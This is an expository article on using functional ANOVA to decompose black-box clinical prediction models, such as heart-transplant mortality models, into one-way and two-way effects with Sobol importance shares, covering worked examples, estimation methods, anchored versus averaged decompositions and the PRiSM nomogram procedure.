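# Functional ANOVA as an explanation of black-box clinical prediction models: what one-way and two-way effects show

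## What does it mean to explain a clinical prediction model by one-way and two-way effects?

Functional ANOVA (functional analysis of variance) rewrites a function of many variables as a sum of simpler functions, each of which depends on only a few of those variables. Statisticians developed it for theoretical purposes, and since the early 2000s researchers have also used it to examine machine-learned models that nobody can read directly. In medicine the function is usually a clinical prediction model, a formula or program that estimates a patient's risk of some outcome from recorded data. Functional ANOVA splits that estimate into parts that depend on single predictors, parts that depend on pairs of predictors, and a remainder.

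Clinicians use prediction models to diagnose patients, estimate prognosis, choose treatments and allocate donor organs. In *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026) modelled death within a year of a heart transplant, which is hard to predict. They used US registry records for 50,356 adults, 10.0% of whom died within the year. Most of their models used 22 predictors, including creatinine clearance (a measure of kidney function), bilirubin (a marker of liver trouble) and the time the donor heart spent without a blood supply.

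### Readable models and black boxes

The traditional tool for such a task is logistic regression, which works on the log-odds scale. The odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A risk of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or log-odds of about −2.2. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a model can add any number of contributions and the total will still convert to a risk between 0 and 100%. Adding 0.7 to the log-odds roughly doubles the odds, which raises a risk of 10% to about 18% and a risk of 50% to about 67%.

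A logistic regression gives each predictor one coefficient, multiplies it by the patient's value and sums the results, so a reader can see from the coefficients what each predictor does. But as Pigot and colleagues point out, such models generally assume straight-line relationships on the log-odds scale, and they include an interaction between two predictors only if the analyst specified it beforehand.

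Tree ensembles and neural networks drop both restrictions. A random forest or a gradient-boosted model combines many decision trees, often hundreds, each of which sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no splits. A neural network passes the data through layers of weighted sums. Both kinds of model can pick up thresholds, U-shaped risks and interactions that nobody specified. But in a tree ensemble, creatinine may appear in thousands of splits, each under different conditions on the other predictors, so no single number describes its effect. People call such models black boxes because one can obtain their predictions, but their form is too complex to read. Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*, warn that this opacity can make it hard or even impossible to identify how specific risk factors influence survival, and that it can conceal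 biases against minority patients.

The usual performance measures, AUROC and calibration, do not help with this, because a model can do well on both for reasons that would alarm a doctor. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who does not, with 0.5 as chance. The five models that Pigot and colleagues started from had modest AUROCs, between 0.619 and 0.646, on patients from later years than the training data. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of the patients given a 10% risk die. A model can have the same AUROC as another but much worse calibration. For example, halving every predicted risk ruins the calibration but leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the patients are still ranked in the same order.

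### One formula, two outputs

Functional ANOVA writes the model's prediction for a patient with data *x* as

$$\text{log-odds}(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + r(x)$$

The constant *f*₀ is the average prediction. Each *f*ᵢ is a one-way effect, the part of the prediction that depends on one predictor alone (many papers call it a main effect). Each *f*ᵢⱼ is a two-way effect, or pairwise interaction, the part that depends on two predictors jointly after their one-way effects are subtracted. The higher-order remainder, *r*, contains the effects that involve three or more predictors jointly.

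Suppose a model uses only two yes-or-no predictors, kidney failure and mechanical ventilation, and each is present in half the patients, independently of the other. The model gives log-odds of −4 to a patient with neither, −3 to a patient with one of them and 0 to a patient with both, which are risks of about 2%, 5% and 50%. The constant is the average log-odds, −2.5. Kidney failure has a one-way effect of +1 when present and −1 when absent, and so does ventilation. For a patient with both, the constant and the one-way effects add up to −0.5, and the two-way effect is the 0.5 needed to reach the model's output of 0.

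A model with 22 predictors has 22 one-way effects and 231 two-way effects. The remainder covers the more than four million larger groups of predictors. The full sum always equals the prediction exactly, so the formula does not by itself explain the model. The explanation comes from reading the one-way and two-way effects and ignoring the remainder, which is reasonable only if the remainder is small. In the experiments in *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026), one-way and two-way effects often captured most of the variation in a model's output. That is encouraging, but anyone explaining a particular clinical model still has to measure how much of its variation these effects capture.

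The split between one-way and two-way effects also needs a rule. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues show in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that effects can be moved freely between the one-way and two-way terms without changing any prediction. In the example above, an analyst could set both one-way effects to zero and assign everything to the two-way effect. The predictions would be identical, but the two factors would appear to matter only in combination. Functional ANOVA prevents this by assigning to the two-way effect only what one-way effects cannot represent.

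One output of functional ANOVA is a set of plots, with a curve for each one-way effect and a surface or heat map for each two-way effect. Pigot and colleagues checked their curves against IMPACT, a published points score whose workings they already knew. The curve for bilirubin stepped at 17.1, 34.2 and 68.4 micromoles per litre, and the curve for creatinine clearance stepped at 30 and 50 millilitres per minute. These are the thresholds that define the score. For logistic regression, the method returned straight lines and no interactions, as it should.

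The other output is each effect's importance share, which is the variance of that effect across patients divided by the variance of the model's predictions. In the invented example, kidney failure and ventilation have shares of 44% each and the pair has 11%. These shares are useful for ranking effects, but Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* that importance scores in general do not show whether high values raise or lower the risk, or at what value a predictor starts to matter. This also applies to a share read without its curve, since kidney failure would still have 44% if it lowered the log-odds by as much as it raises them here.

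An effect's share of variance also describes the model's predictions rather than the deaths themselves. In a model with an AUROC of 0.63, one predictor could account for half the variance of the predictions and still be little help to a doctor in judging who will die.

Both outputs describe the model's behaviour over a whole set of patients. A SHAP value, probably the best-known explanation in clinical papers, is instead one predictor's share of one patient's prediction. When predictors are independent, you can calculate SHAP values from the functional ANOVA effects by dividing each interaction equally among the predictors involved. In the example, the patient with both conditions would get 1.25 for kidney failure and 1.25 for ventilation, and you could no longer see the interaction separately.

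### Not the ANOVA test

Most medical readers know ANOVA as a significance test that compares group means. Its F-score is the variation between the group means divided by the variation within the groups. Machine-learning researchers often use this test to filter candidate predictors before fitting a model, by checking whether each predictor's average value differs between patients who had the outcome and patients who did not.

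*Machine Learning Prediction of 90-Day Readmission and Mortality in General Internal Medicine*, for instance, ranked predictors by F-score and kept the top 20 for readmission and the top 10 for death. Code status, which records a patient's wishes about resuscitation, had the highest F-score for death (108.4), followed by albumin (68.0). For readmission, the number of emergency visits in the past year had the highest F-score, at only 27.2. *Comparative Evaluation of Feature Selection Strategies for ICU Mortality Prediction* compared ANOVA with five other selection methods, one of them based on Shapley values. This ANOVA is not functional ANOVA, though a reader could easily assume it is after seeing it listed with Shapley values.

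The F-score and functional ANOVA both divide up variance, hence the name ANOVA, but they use different inputs. The F-score is calculated from the outcome without a model, whereas functional ANOVA decomposes a model's output and can be applied to a risk score without knowing which patients lived or died. The results can also differ sharply. If a blood measurement is dangerous when very low and when very high, its average may be the same in survivors and in those who died. Its F-score would then be near zero, while a tree ensemble that had learned the U-shape would show a large one-way effect. The F-score also cannot reveal interactions, because it assesses predictors one at a time.

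Statisticians also use "functional ANOVA" for another method, in which each observation is a curve, such as a day's blood-pressure trace, and the analyst splits the curves by experimental factors. *Bayesian functional ANOVA modeling using Gaussian process prior distributions* describes that method, where "functional" refers to the data rather than to a prediction function.

### Where the decomposition came from

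The idea first appeared in the study of U-statistics, before it was used to explain models. In 1948, Hoeffding studied these statistics in *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*. A U-statistic is the average of some function over every possible selection of a few observations from a sample; the ordinary sample variance is one example. The decomposition now named after Hoeffding breaks such a statistic into parts of increasing order. The part built from single observations is a sum of independent terms, so the central limit theorem applies to it directly, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Hoeffding decomposition* explains.

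The importance shares come from a different source, the study of mathematical models in science and engineering. Sobol' (1990), in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, proved a decomposition theorem of the same kind and added a random-sampling algorithm for estimating how sensitive a function is to any group of its variables. Most papers cite the 1993 English version. The shares are called Sobol indices when the predictors are independent. Sobol' (2001) uses the term "ANOVA-representation" and describes the indices as a tool for studying the model as a whole rather than one particular solution.

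In *The Use of Polynomial Splines and Their Tensor Products*, Stone (1994) estimated an unknown regression function, including in logistic regression, by approximating it with a sum of functions of at most *d* variables each. When *d* is 2, this sum is the formula above without its remainder.

Giles Hooker then applied the decomposition to machine-learned functions, measuring in 2004 how much of a black box's behaviour is lost when a sum of low-dimensional functions replaces it. In 2007 Hooker addressed dependent inputs, arguing that common diagnostics can put too much weight on a function's behaviour where there are hardly any data. This matters in medicine because measurements tend to be correlated, and a calculation that treats them as independent will evaluate the model on combinations of values that no patient has. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*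 (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) credits Hoeffding with the case of independent variables, and Stone and then Hooker with the extension to dependent ones.

### Describing, replacing or building

Clinical papers put one-way and two-way effects to three different uses, and what happens to the remainder depends on which it is.

A hospital may keep a black-box model in service and use its one-way and two-way effects as documentation. The model still calculates every patient's risk, so any part of its predictions that these effects leave out affects patients without being documented. Cynthia Rudin objected to this arrangement in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), arguing that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable in themselves.

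The effects can also replace the black box. Pigot and colleagues' procedure, PRiSM, takes the one-way and two-way effects from a trained model, then uses a regression that shrinks weak terms to zero to decide, from the observed deaths, which effects to keep and how heavily to weight them. The result is a nomogram, a chart on which a clinician adds up points to reach a risk. For their neural network, PRiSM kept 30 of the 253 candidate effects, 20 one-way and 10 two-way. David Köhler and colleagues, in *Achieving interpretable machine learning by functional decomposition of black-box models*, likewise replaced the prediction function with a surrogate made of simpler functions. After such a replacement, the remainder no longer contributes to any patient's prediction, so what matters is whether the new model predicts as well as the black box did.

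The last option is to build an additive model from the start instead of a black box. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is the most common choice in recent clinical work. It learns a flexible curve for each predictor from small boosted trees, then adds the pairs of predictors that improve its performance. *Explainable Boosting Machine in Sepsis Prediction Using Platelet Metabolomics* gives its formula as a constant plus one-way and two-way terms, with no remainder. Effects can still shift between the one-way and two-way terms, which is the problem that Lengerich and colleagues raised.

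Clinical papers differ on whether this makes a model less accurate. *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score*, a study from Ontario, describes EBMs as sacrificing accuracy for explainability, while the sepsis paper describes their performance as state-of-the-art. The heart-transplant data showed no visible loss of accuracy, since the EBM's AUROC of 0.647 matched the best of the five original models. It would be rash to generalise from that, because the signal in those data was weak, so a more complicated model had little extra to capture.

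### What an effect is a claim about

Suppose a curve shows risk falling as a variable increases. A reader can take this to mean that the model predicts lower risk at higher values, that patients in some population with higher values have lower risk, or that raising the value lowers a patient's risk. The same curve can illustrate all three claims, though they are very different.

An effect can describe a model correctly without describing a cause. Padmanabhan and colleagues retell an old example in which a record of asthma lowered a model's predicted risk of complications. The pattern was arguably true of the patients in the data, because doctors treated people with asthma aggressively and they did better. But asthma itself does not protect patients, and a hospital that used the model to decide who could safely go home would have withdrawn the care that produced the pattern.

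The decomposition directly supports only claims about the model, and even those depend on how the decomposition is calculated. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) distinguishes a marginal version, which underlies explanations that are "true to the model", from a conditional one. In a talk, *There Is No Free Variable Importance*, Hooker similarly distinguishes insight into how a model works from insight into the processes that generated the data.

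Drawing conclusions about a population from a model requires knowing that the model fits that population, and for how long. In the transplant registry, the share of patients who were in intensive care before surgery rose from 29.5% in the training years (2000–2016) to 55.1% in 2020–2022. Use of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs, rose from 0.6% to 6.1%. If a model added a fixed amount to the log-odds of every patient on that machine, the variance of this effect would be nearly ten times larger in the later group, and its importance share would probably rise too, even though the model had not changed.

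Causal claims need further evidence. Pigot and colleagues found a two-way effect in their neural network between creatinine clearance and the patient's clinical status at the time of transplant, which suggests that poor kidney function may carry a different risk in different circumstances. They call such patterns hypothesis-generating rather than causal. That seems right, because the effect describes how predictions vary between patients who differ in kidney function, not what would happen if a patient's kidney function improved.

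## How are the effects and their importance shares calculated?

Every effect in a functional ANOVA is an average of the model's predictions minus other averages. The calculation is simplest when the predictors are independent, meaning that one of a patient's values gives no information about the others. Clinical measurements are rarely independent, and Ferrere and colleagues use a version generalised to correlated predictors, but the standard formulas assume independence.

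Write $F(x)$ for the log-odds that a model gives to a patient with data $x$, and $E$ for an average over patients. The constant is the overall mean, $f_0 = E[F(X)]$. For the one-way effect of predictor $i$, fix that predictor at some value, average over all the others and subtract the constant:

$$f_i(x_i) = E[F(X) \mid X_i = x_i] - f_0$$

For a two-way effect, fix two predictors, average over the rest and subtract everything of lower order:

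$$f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) = E[F(X) \mid X_i = x_i, X_j = x_j] - f_i(x_i) - f_j(x_j) - f_0$$

The same calculation works for larger groups of predictors, and *High Dimensional Model Representation as a Glass Box in Supervised Machine Learning* (Bastian and Rabitz, 2018) gives it for groups of any size.

### A score worked by hand

Suppose a score uses two signs, A and B, each coded 1 if present and 0 if absent. Half the patients have A and half have B, independently. The score is

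$$\text{log-odds} = -3 + A + B + 2AB$$

This example uses the earlier model of kidney failure and ventilation but raises every patient's log-odds by 1, so only the constant will differ. A quarter of the patients have neither sign, with log-odds of −3. A quarter have only A and a quarter have only B, each with log-odds of −2. The last quarter have both signs, with log-odds of 1.

The mean of these four values is −1.5. Patients with A have log-odds of −2 or 1, which average −0.5, so the one-way effect of A when present is −0.5 − (−1.5) = +1. Patients without A average −2.5, so the effect when absent is −1. The effects of B are the same by symmetry, and the two-way effect is again the score minus the mean and both one-way effects.

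| Signs present | Log-odds | Constant | Effect of A | Effect of B | Two-way effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 | +0.5 |
| A only | −2 | −1.5 | +1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| B only | −2 | −1.5 | −1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Both | 1 | −1.5 | +1 | +1 | +0.5 |

The variance of an effect is the average of its square, because its mean is zero. That gives 1 for A, 1 for B and 0.25 for the pair. The variance of the log-odds is 2.25, the sum of the three. Dividing each effect's variance by 2.25 gives the same importance shares as before: 44.4% for A, 44.4% for B and 11.1% for the pair.

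The two-way effect thus has the smallest share, even though AB has the largest coefficient in the score, 2. This is because functional ANOVA assigns most of the product term's variance to one-way effects. The term 2AB averages 1 among patients with A and is always 0 among patients without A. A one-way effect of A can represent that difference, so the decomposition assigns it to A. The coefficient of 1 on A would by itself produce a one-way effect of ±0.5. The product term adds another ±0.5, which doubles the effect and quadruples its variance. The variance of 2AB alone is 0.75, and only a third of that is two-way.

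The two-way share can be much smaller than a third. Bastian and Rabitz analyse products of independent predictors and show that the split depends on the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. When two predictors have the same coefficient of variation ρ, the two-way share of their product is ρ²/(2 + ρ²). For two signs that each occur in half the patients, ρ is 1 and the share is a third. For two measurements whose standard deviations are a fifth of their means, the share is 2%, so the effects of a model that multiplies them would look almost purely additive.

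A one-way effect also averages over dissimilar patients. Changing A from absent to present adds 1 to the log-odds of a patient without B and 3 to those of a patient with B, but the one-way effect of A rises by 2, which is wrong for both. The constant, a log-odds of −1.5, corresponds to a risk of 18%, while the average risk of these patients is 25%, because averaging log-odds and then converting to a risk gives a different result from averaging the risks.

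### Why the variances add up

It is no accident that the three variances in the example sum to the total. Each effect averages to zero. For a one-way effect this is immediate, since the average of $E[F(X) \mid X_i = x_i]$ over all values of $x_i$ is the overall mean, and the formula subtracts exactly that. A two-way effect meets a stricter condition: it averages to zero over either of its predictors while the other stays fixed. Hold $x_i$ fixed and average the formula for $f_{ij}$ over $x_j$. The joint average becomes $f_0 + f_i(x_i)$, the term $f_j$ averages to zero, and what remains is

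$$f_0 + f_i(x_i) - f_i(x_i) - 0 - f_0 = 0$$

In the table, half of the patients with A have a two-way effect of −0.5 and the other half have +0.5, so the effects average to zero. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) calls this the vanishing condition.

It follows that any two different effects are uncorrelated, because one of them must depend on a predictor that the other lacks. Averaging their product over that predictor first, with the other predictors held fixed, gives zero, since the effect that lacks the predictor stays constant and the other averages to zero. The product's overall average is therefore also zero. This argument requires the predictors to be independent. If they are correlated, holding the others fixed changes the distribution of the one being averaged, and the effect no longer averages to zero.

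The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariances. Here the covariances are all zero, which leaves

$$\mathrm{Var}(F) = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(f_i) + \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{Var}(f_{ij}) + \mathrm{Var}(r)$$

This equation also gives the error from leaving effects out. Dropping the two-way effect from the example makes every patient's log-odds wrong by 0.5, so the mean squared error is 0.25, which equals the variance of the dropped effect. No other sum of a function of A and a function of B has a smaller mean squared error. Rahman (2013), in *Approximation Errors in Truncated Dimensional Decompositions*, states the general result that, for independent variables, cutting the ANOVA sum off at a given order gives the smallest mean squared error of any approximation of that order.

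Numerical analysts summarise the same information as an "effective dimension". *Dimension-wise Integration of High-dimensional Functions with Applications to Finance* (Griebel and Holtz, 2010) defines one version as the lowest order of interaction at which the retained effects account for a chosen proportion of the variance, often 99%. For the A-and-B score it is 2, since the one-way effects account for only 88.9%.

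### Sobol indices

Dividing the variance equation by $\mathrm{Var}(F)$ turns each term into its importance share, or Sobol index. The first-order index of a predictor and the second-order index of a pair are

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f_i)}{\mathrm{Var}(F)}, \qquad S_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f_{ij})}{\mathrm{Var}(F)}$$

The total index, $T_i$, is the sum of predictor $i$'s first-order index and the indices of all pairs, triples and larger groups that include it. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) attributes it to Homma and Saltelli in 1996. In the example, A has a first-order index of 44.4% and a total index of 44.4 + 11.1 = 55.6%. B has the same total index, and the two add up to 111.1% because both include the interaction. First-order and second-order indices are parts of a whole, but total indices overlap, so a pie chart of them would be meaningless.

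One can calculate the total index of predictor $i$ without working out the separate interactions, by fixing every other predictor, measuring the variance of the model's output as $i$ varies, averaging that variance over patients and dividing by $\mathrm{Var}(F)$. Among patients without B, the log-odds vary between −3 and −2 with A, a variance of 0.25. Among patients with B, they vary between −2 and 1, a variance of 2.25. The average is 1.25, and dividing it by $\mathrm{Var}(F)$, which is also 2.25, again gives 55.6%.

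This shortcut matters because a model with *p* inputs has $2^p - 1$ indices, as *Global sensitivity analysis of computer models with functional inputs* (2008) points out, so a 22-predictor model has more than four million. Two indices per predictor, first-order and total, are already informative. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) interprets a small gap between them as a sign that the predictor has no interactions and a large gap as a sign of strong ones. The gap does not show which other predictors are involved. When the predictors are independent, the gap equals the squared form of Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic, a popular measure of interaction strength. Herbinger and colleagues warn that there is no agreed threshold for a high value of that statistic.

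A table of "pairwise importance" is also ambiguous, because it could contain either of two numbers. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) defines the importance of a set of variables as how much of the variance those variables explain. By that definition, A and B together have an importance of 100%, because the score contains nothing else. Subtracting their two first-order indices leaves 11.1%, which is the share from the two-way effect alone.

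### Estimating the averages from patients

In practice the exact distribution of patients is unknown, so the averages have to be estimated from the trained model and a list of records. Walters, Ortega-Martorell and colleagues (2023), in *How to Open a Black Box Classifier for Tabular Data*, which sets out the general form of the PRiSM procedure, do this by overwriting values in the records. To find the one-way effect of creatinine clearance at 40 millilitres per minute, for example, an analyst replaces every training patient's recorded clearance with 40 and leaves the other values unchanged. The analyst then runs the model on the altered records, averages the log-odds and subtracts the average for the unaltered records. Repeating this at many clearance values gives a curve. For a two-way effect, the analyst overwrites two variables at a time, averages the log-odds, and subtracts the constant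 and the two one-way effects.

A one-way effect is a partial-dependence plot shifted to average zero. Analysts usually evaluate it on a grid, which according to Herbinger and colleagues may consist of evenly spaced values, randomly chosen observed values or quantiles. The choice of grid hardly changes the plot, but it does affect the importance share. The share is a variance over patients, so each grid point has to be weighted in proportion to the number of patients near it. With an unweighted variance over an evenly spaced grid, a steep rise at clearances that few patients have will inflate the share.

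The number of predictions needed to compute an effect is the number of values at which it is evaluated times the number of patients in each average. If the effect is evaluated at every patient's own values, this is the square of the sample size, or about 2.5 billion predictions for the 50,356 adults in the heart-transplant registry. A grid of 20 values reduces this to about a million for a one-way effect, but a two-way effect on a 20-by-20 grid still needs 20 million, and all 231 pairs need 4.7 billion. Averaging over 1,000 randomly chosen patients would reduce the total for the pairs to 92 million but add some sampling error. Computing every higher-order effect as well requires computation that doubles with each added predictor, which Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, call intractable in many applications.

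One can estimate the shares without computing the curves. A sampling approach that goes back to Sobol' draws two patients at random and builds a hybrid record with the first patient's value for predictor $i$ and the second patient's values for all other predictors. The model then scores the first patient and the hybrid. These two records have only predictor $i$ in common, so over many draws the covariance of their scores equals the variance of the one-way effect. With 10,000 draws and 22 predictors, estimating all the one-way shares takes 230,000 predictions.

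When all predictors are categorical, exact calculation is possible in principle. Ferrere and colleagues propose a method that needs only the model's predictions and does not assume that the predictors are independent. After one up-front computation, it can explain predictions for any number of patients at once. In its dense form, however, the method requires solving a system of equations as large as the full grid of category combinations. That grid has about 4.2 million combinations for 22 yes/no predictors and more than two quadrillion for 22 predictors with five categories each.

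### Exact averages for trees

*An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance* (Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2014) introduced a way to calculate the averages exactly for random forests, where researchers had previously relied on sampling. The paper studied the performance of algorithms, not medicine. Its predictors were hyperparameters, the settings someone chooses before running an algorithm, and the output was how well or how fast the algorithm performed.

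A decision tree divides the input space into boxes, one for each leaf, and predicts the same number everywhere in a box. To average over all the other inputs with A fixed, the method discards the leaves incompatible with the chosen value of A. It then weights each remaining leaf's prediction by the fraction of the other inputs' range that its box covers, and adds up the results. A tree for the invented score has four leaves. With A present, the leaves with −2 and 1 remain, each covers half the range of B, and the weighted sum is −0.5, as before. One pass through the leaves gives the exact average, so the computing time grows with the number of leaves rather than the number of possible input combinations.

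Hutter and colleagues tested this on a text-analysis algorithm whose performance they knew at all 288 points of a grid of settings. A forest fitted to a random 100 of those points gave averages close to the true ones. One setting, the batch size, accounted for 65% of the variation in performance, and its interaction with the setting for how quickly the algorithm discards old information accounted for another 18%. In 16 other combinations of a problem-solving program and a benchmark, one-way effects explained between 20% and 88% of the variation and two-way effects explained up to 45%. Computing the one-way effects never took much more than two minutes. Computing the two-way effects took up to six hours for CPLEX, an optimisation program with 76 settings and therefore 2,850 pairs.

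van Rijn and Hutter (2018), in *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets*, then used the shares to rank the settings of three common machine-learning methods on 100 datasets. They checked the rankings by fixing one setting at a time, tuning the others and seeing how much performance suffered, and the settings with large shares did turn out to be the important ones to tune. A clinical team has no equivalent experiment, because it cannot assign patients a different age or bilirubin level and see who dies.

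Applying the method to patients also requires different weights. Hutter and colleagues gave every value of a setting equal weight, which is sensible because settings have no natural frequency. With patients, equal weighting would treat a condition that 2% of them have as though half of them had it. FastPD, Liu and colleagues' algorithm, performs the same sum over leaves but weights each leaf by the proportion of actual patients whose other values fall inside its box. It sorts the patients through each tree once, stores the results, and looks them up for every point where an effect is needed. Its running time therefore grows with the number of patients plus the number of points, whereas the overwriting method's running time grows with the product of the two. FastPD's running time still rises exponentially with tree depth, so it suits shallow trees best.

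An older shortcut by Friedman (2001) approximates the weights using the number of training patients in each branch. Liu and colleagues show that when predictors are correlated, methods built on this approximation can produce estimates that don't converge to the right answer, however many patients there are, and can explain two trees differently even when their predictions are identical.

A real model contains many trees. The one-way effect of A in a sum of trees is the sum of its one-way effects in each tree. Importance shares do not add up in this way, so it is better to combine the effects first and then calculate the shares. Hutter and colleagues calculated the shares for each tree and reported their mean and standard deviation. This gives a sense of the uncertainty, but the shares then include quirks of single trees that largely cancel out in the forest's prediction.

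Boosted trees for a yes/no outcome normally add their outputs on the log-odds scale, whereas a random forest usually averages probabilities, so the exact method gives effects on log-odds for boosted trees and on risk for a forest.

Exact calculation is also possible for models other than trees. *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov-Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (2026) does it for a boosted model made of smooth functions, with no sampling and only a small error from binning. It takes each predictor's distribution from the training data and treats the predictors as independent. Under that weighting, the variances of the effects sum to the total variance of the model's predictions, but the averages can include combinations of values that no patient has.

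### Averaging over patients or fixing a reference patient

All these methods remove the other predictors by averaging over them, but the analyst can instead set them to fixed reference values. *On decompositions of multivariate functions* (Kuo, Sloan and colleagues, 2009) gives a general formula that covers such choices. The analyst picks an operation that removes a predictor from the function, and that operation determines the decomposition. Other authors describe this as choosing a measure, which is a rule for how much weight each combination of values gets. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) stresses that the decomposition is unique for a given measure and changes with the measure.

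Two measures are common. In Griebel and Holtz, the Lebesgue measure weights all points of a unit cube equally and leads to the classical ANOVA. The Dirac measure puts all the weight on a single point, the anchor, and leads to the anchored ANOVA. Walters and colleagues use both names for clinical and other tabular data, but their Lebesgue measure weights points by how the patients are distributed, and their anchor is the median of every predictor. The use of "partial dependence" also varies, so it is safer to check a paper's formula than to rely on its terms. Walters and colleagues liken the Dirac version to partial-dependence plots, while Liu and colleagues and Herbinger and colleagues define partial dependence as an average over the data, which is the Lebesgue version.

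With an anchor $c$, the constant is the model's output for the reference patient, $f_0 = F(c)$. The one-way effect of a predictor is the change in the output when only that predictor differs from its reference value. The two-way effect of a pair is the change when both predictors differ from their reference values, minus their two one-way effects. In the A-and-B score, each sign is present in exactly half the patients, so either value could serve as the median. The table compares averaging with two possible anchors.

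| Effect | Average over patients | Anchor: neither sign | Anchor: both signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −1.5 | −3 | 1 |
| A present | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| A absent | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Two-way, both present | +0.5 | +2 | 0 |
| Two-way, one present | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-way, neither present | +0.5 | 0 | +2 |

Each column reproduces the score exactly for every patient, but how much A matters and which patients have an interaction differ between columns. Anchoring at a patient with neither sign gives the coefficients of the score as written. Many clinicians would find that version the most natural because it starts from a recognisable patient with a risk of about 5% and adds to it, as a table of odds ratios starts from a reference category.

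The averaged version is better for importance shares, because anchored effects are correlated with one another even when the predictors are independent, so their variances don't add up to the total. When the anchor is the absence of both signs, the variances are 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.75 for the pair. Dividing by the total variance of 2.25 gives shares of 11%, 11% and 33%, and the remaining 44% comes from the covariances. The pair is now the most important effect, whereas it was the least important in the averaged version. When the anchor is the presence of both signs, the same calculation gives 100% for A, 100% for B and 33% for the pair.

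Dropping higher-order effects also causes more error in the anchored version. Without its two-way effect, the anchored version of the A-and-B score is wrong by 2 for a quarter of the patients, whichever of the four kinds of patient serves as the anchor. Its mean squared error is therefore 1, four times the averaged version's 0.25. Rahman proves that, for independent variables and an anchor drawn at random, the expected error of an anchored sum is at least four times that of an averaged sum when both stop at one-way effects, and at least eight times when both stop at two-way effects. A well-placed median might do better than a random anchor, but Gunzburger and Labovsky, in *An Efficient and Accurate Numerical Method for High-Dimensional Stochastic Partial Differential Equations*, count sensitivity to the anchor among the main flaws of the approach because a good anchor is hard to choose in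 advance.

People still use anchors because they need far fewer predictions. Without averaging, each grid point takes one prediction, so the 231 two-way effects of a 22-predictor model on 20-by-20 grids take about 92,000 predictions. Averaging over the whole transplant registry would take 4.7 billion. The first medical applications of PRiSM, to intensive care and heart transplants, used anchors.

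Walters and colleagues compared the two measures and found that they produced very similar models. On records of 532 women tested for diabetes, both versions selected the same five one-way effects, with curves of similar shape and size. On German credit data, both versions found the same two-way effect. The averaged version also kept a second one, but its range was only a fifth as large. The accuracy of the models hardly differed.

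The close agreement on the diabetes data is less reassuring than it seems, because the final models there contained only one-way effects, and without interactions an anchored curve and an averaged curve can differ only by a constant. PRiSM's regression step can also correct some of the distortion from a poor anchor. For a yes/no sign, the anchored one-way effect is the averaged one shifted and rescaled, and a regression can undo both changes.

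Rescaling a curve cannot correct its shape. In one of the same paper's artificial tests, the risk is the product of two inputs, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Raising one input from 0.25 to 0.5 adds about 0.85 to the log-odds when the other input is held at its median of 0.5, and about 0.86 when averaging over the other input. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds 1.10 with the other input at its median, but 1.39 with averaging.

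## How are the effects extracted from a trained black box?

A model with 22 predictors has 253 one-way and two-way effects, too many for a clinician to read. Whoever extracts them has to decide which to keep, how much weight to give each one, and whether to fit them to the model's predictions or to the patients' outcomes. Fitting them to the predictions produces a copy of the model, whereas fitting them to the outcomes uses parts of it to build a new one.

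### PRiSM, step by step

PRiSM turns a black box into a nomogram in four steps. Pigot and colleagues first run the trained model on every training patient and convert each predicted risk to log-odds. This works for any model that outputs a probability, including a published score that nobody can retrain.

The second step is to calculate all the one-way and two-way effects, called partial responses in PRiSM, by averaging over the training patients. Each patient's 22 recorded values then become 253 numbers, one for each effect. For example, if a patient has a creatinine clearance of 40, the number for the one-way effect of clearance is the height of the clearance curve at 40. A predictor with several categories, such as the primary diagnosis, has only one column for its one-way effect, so the next step keeps or drops all its categories together.

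The third step is a logistic regression with these 253 numbers as its inputs and the observed deaths as its outcome. It includes an L1 penalty, also known as the lasso. If $\beta_k$ is the coefficient of effect $k$ and $\ell(\beta)$ is the log-likelihood, which is higher when the predicted risks match the deaths better, the regression minimises

$$-\ell(\beta) + \lambda \sum_k |\beta_k|$$

The penalty on each coefficient is λ times its absolute value, so it grows at the same rate however small the coefficient is. If moving a coefficient away from zero improves the fit by less than the added penalty, its best value is exactly zero and the effect drops out. A larger λ therefore gives a shorter nomogram. Pigot and colleagues looked for the smallest set of effects that retained at least 99.8% of the best AUROC on a separate group of patients. They also discarded any effect whose coefficient was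 between −0.1 and 0.1.

The fourth step is to draw the nomogram, which shows the formula

$$\text{log-odds} = \beta_0 + \sum \beta_i f_i(x_i) + \sum \beta_{ij} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

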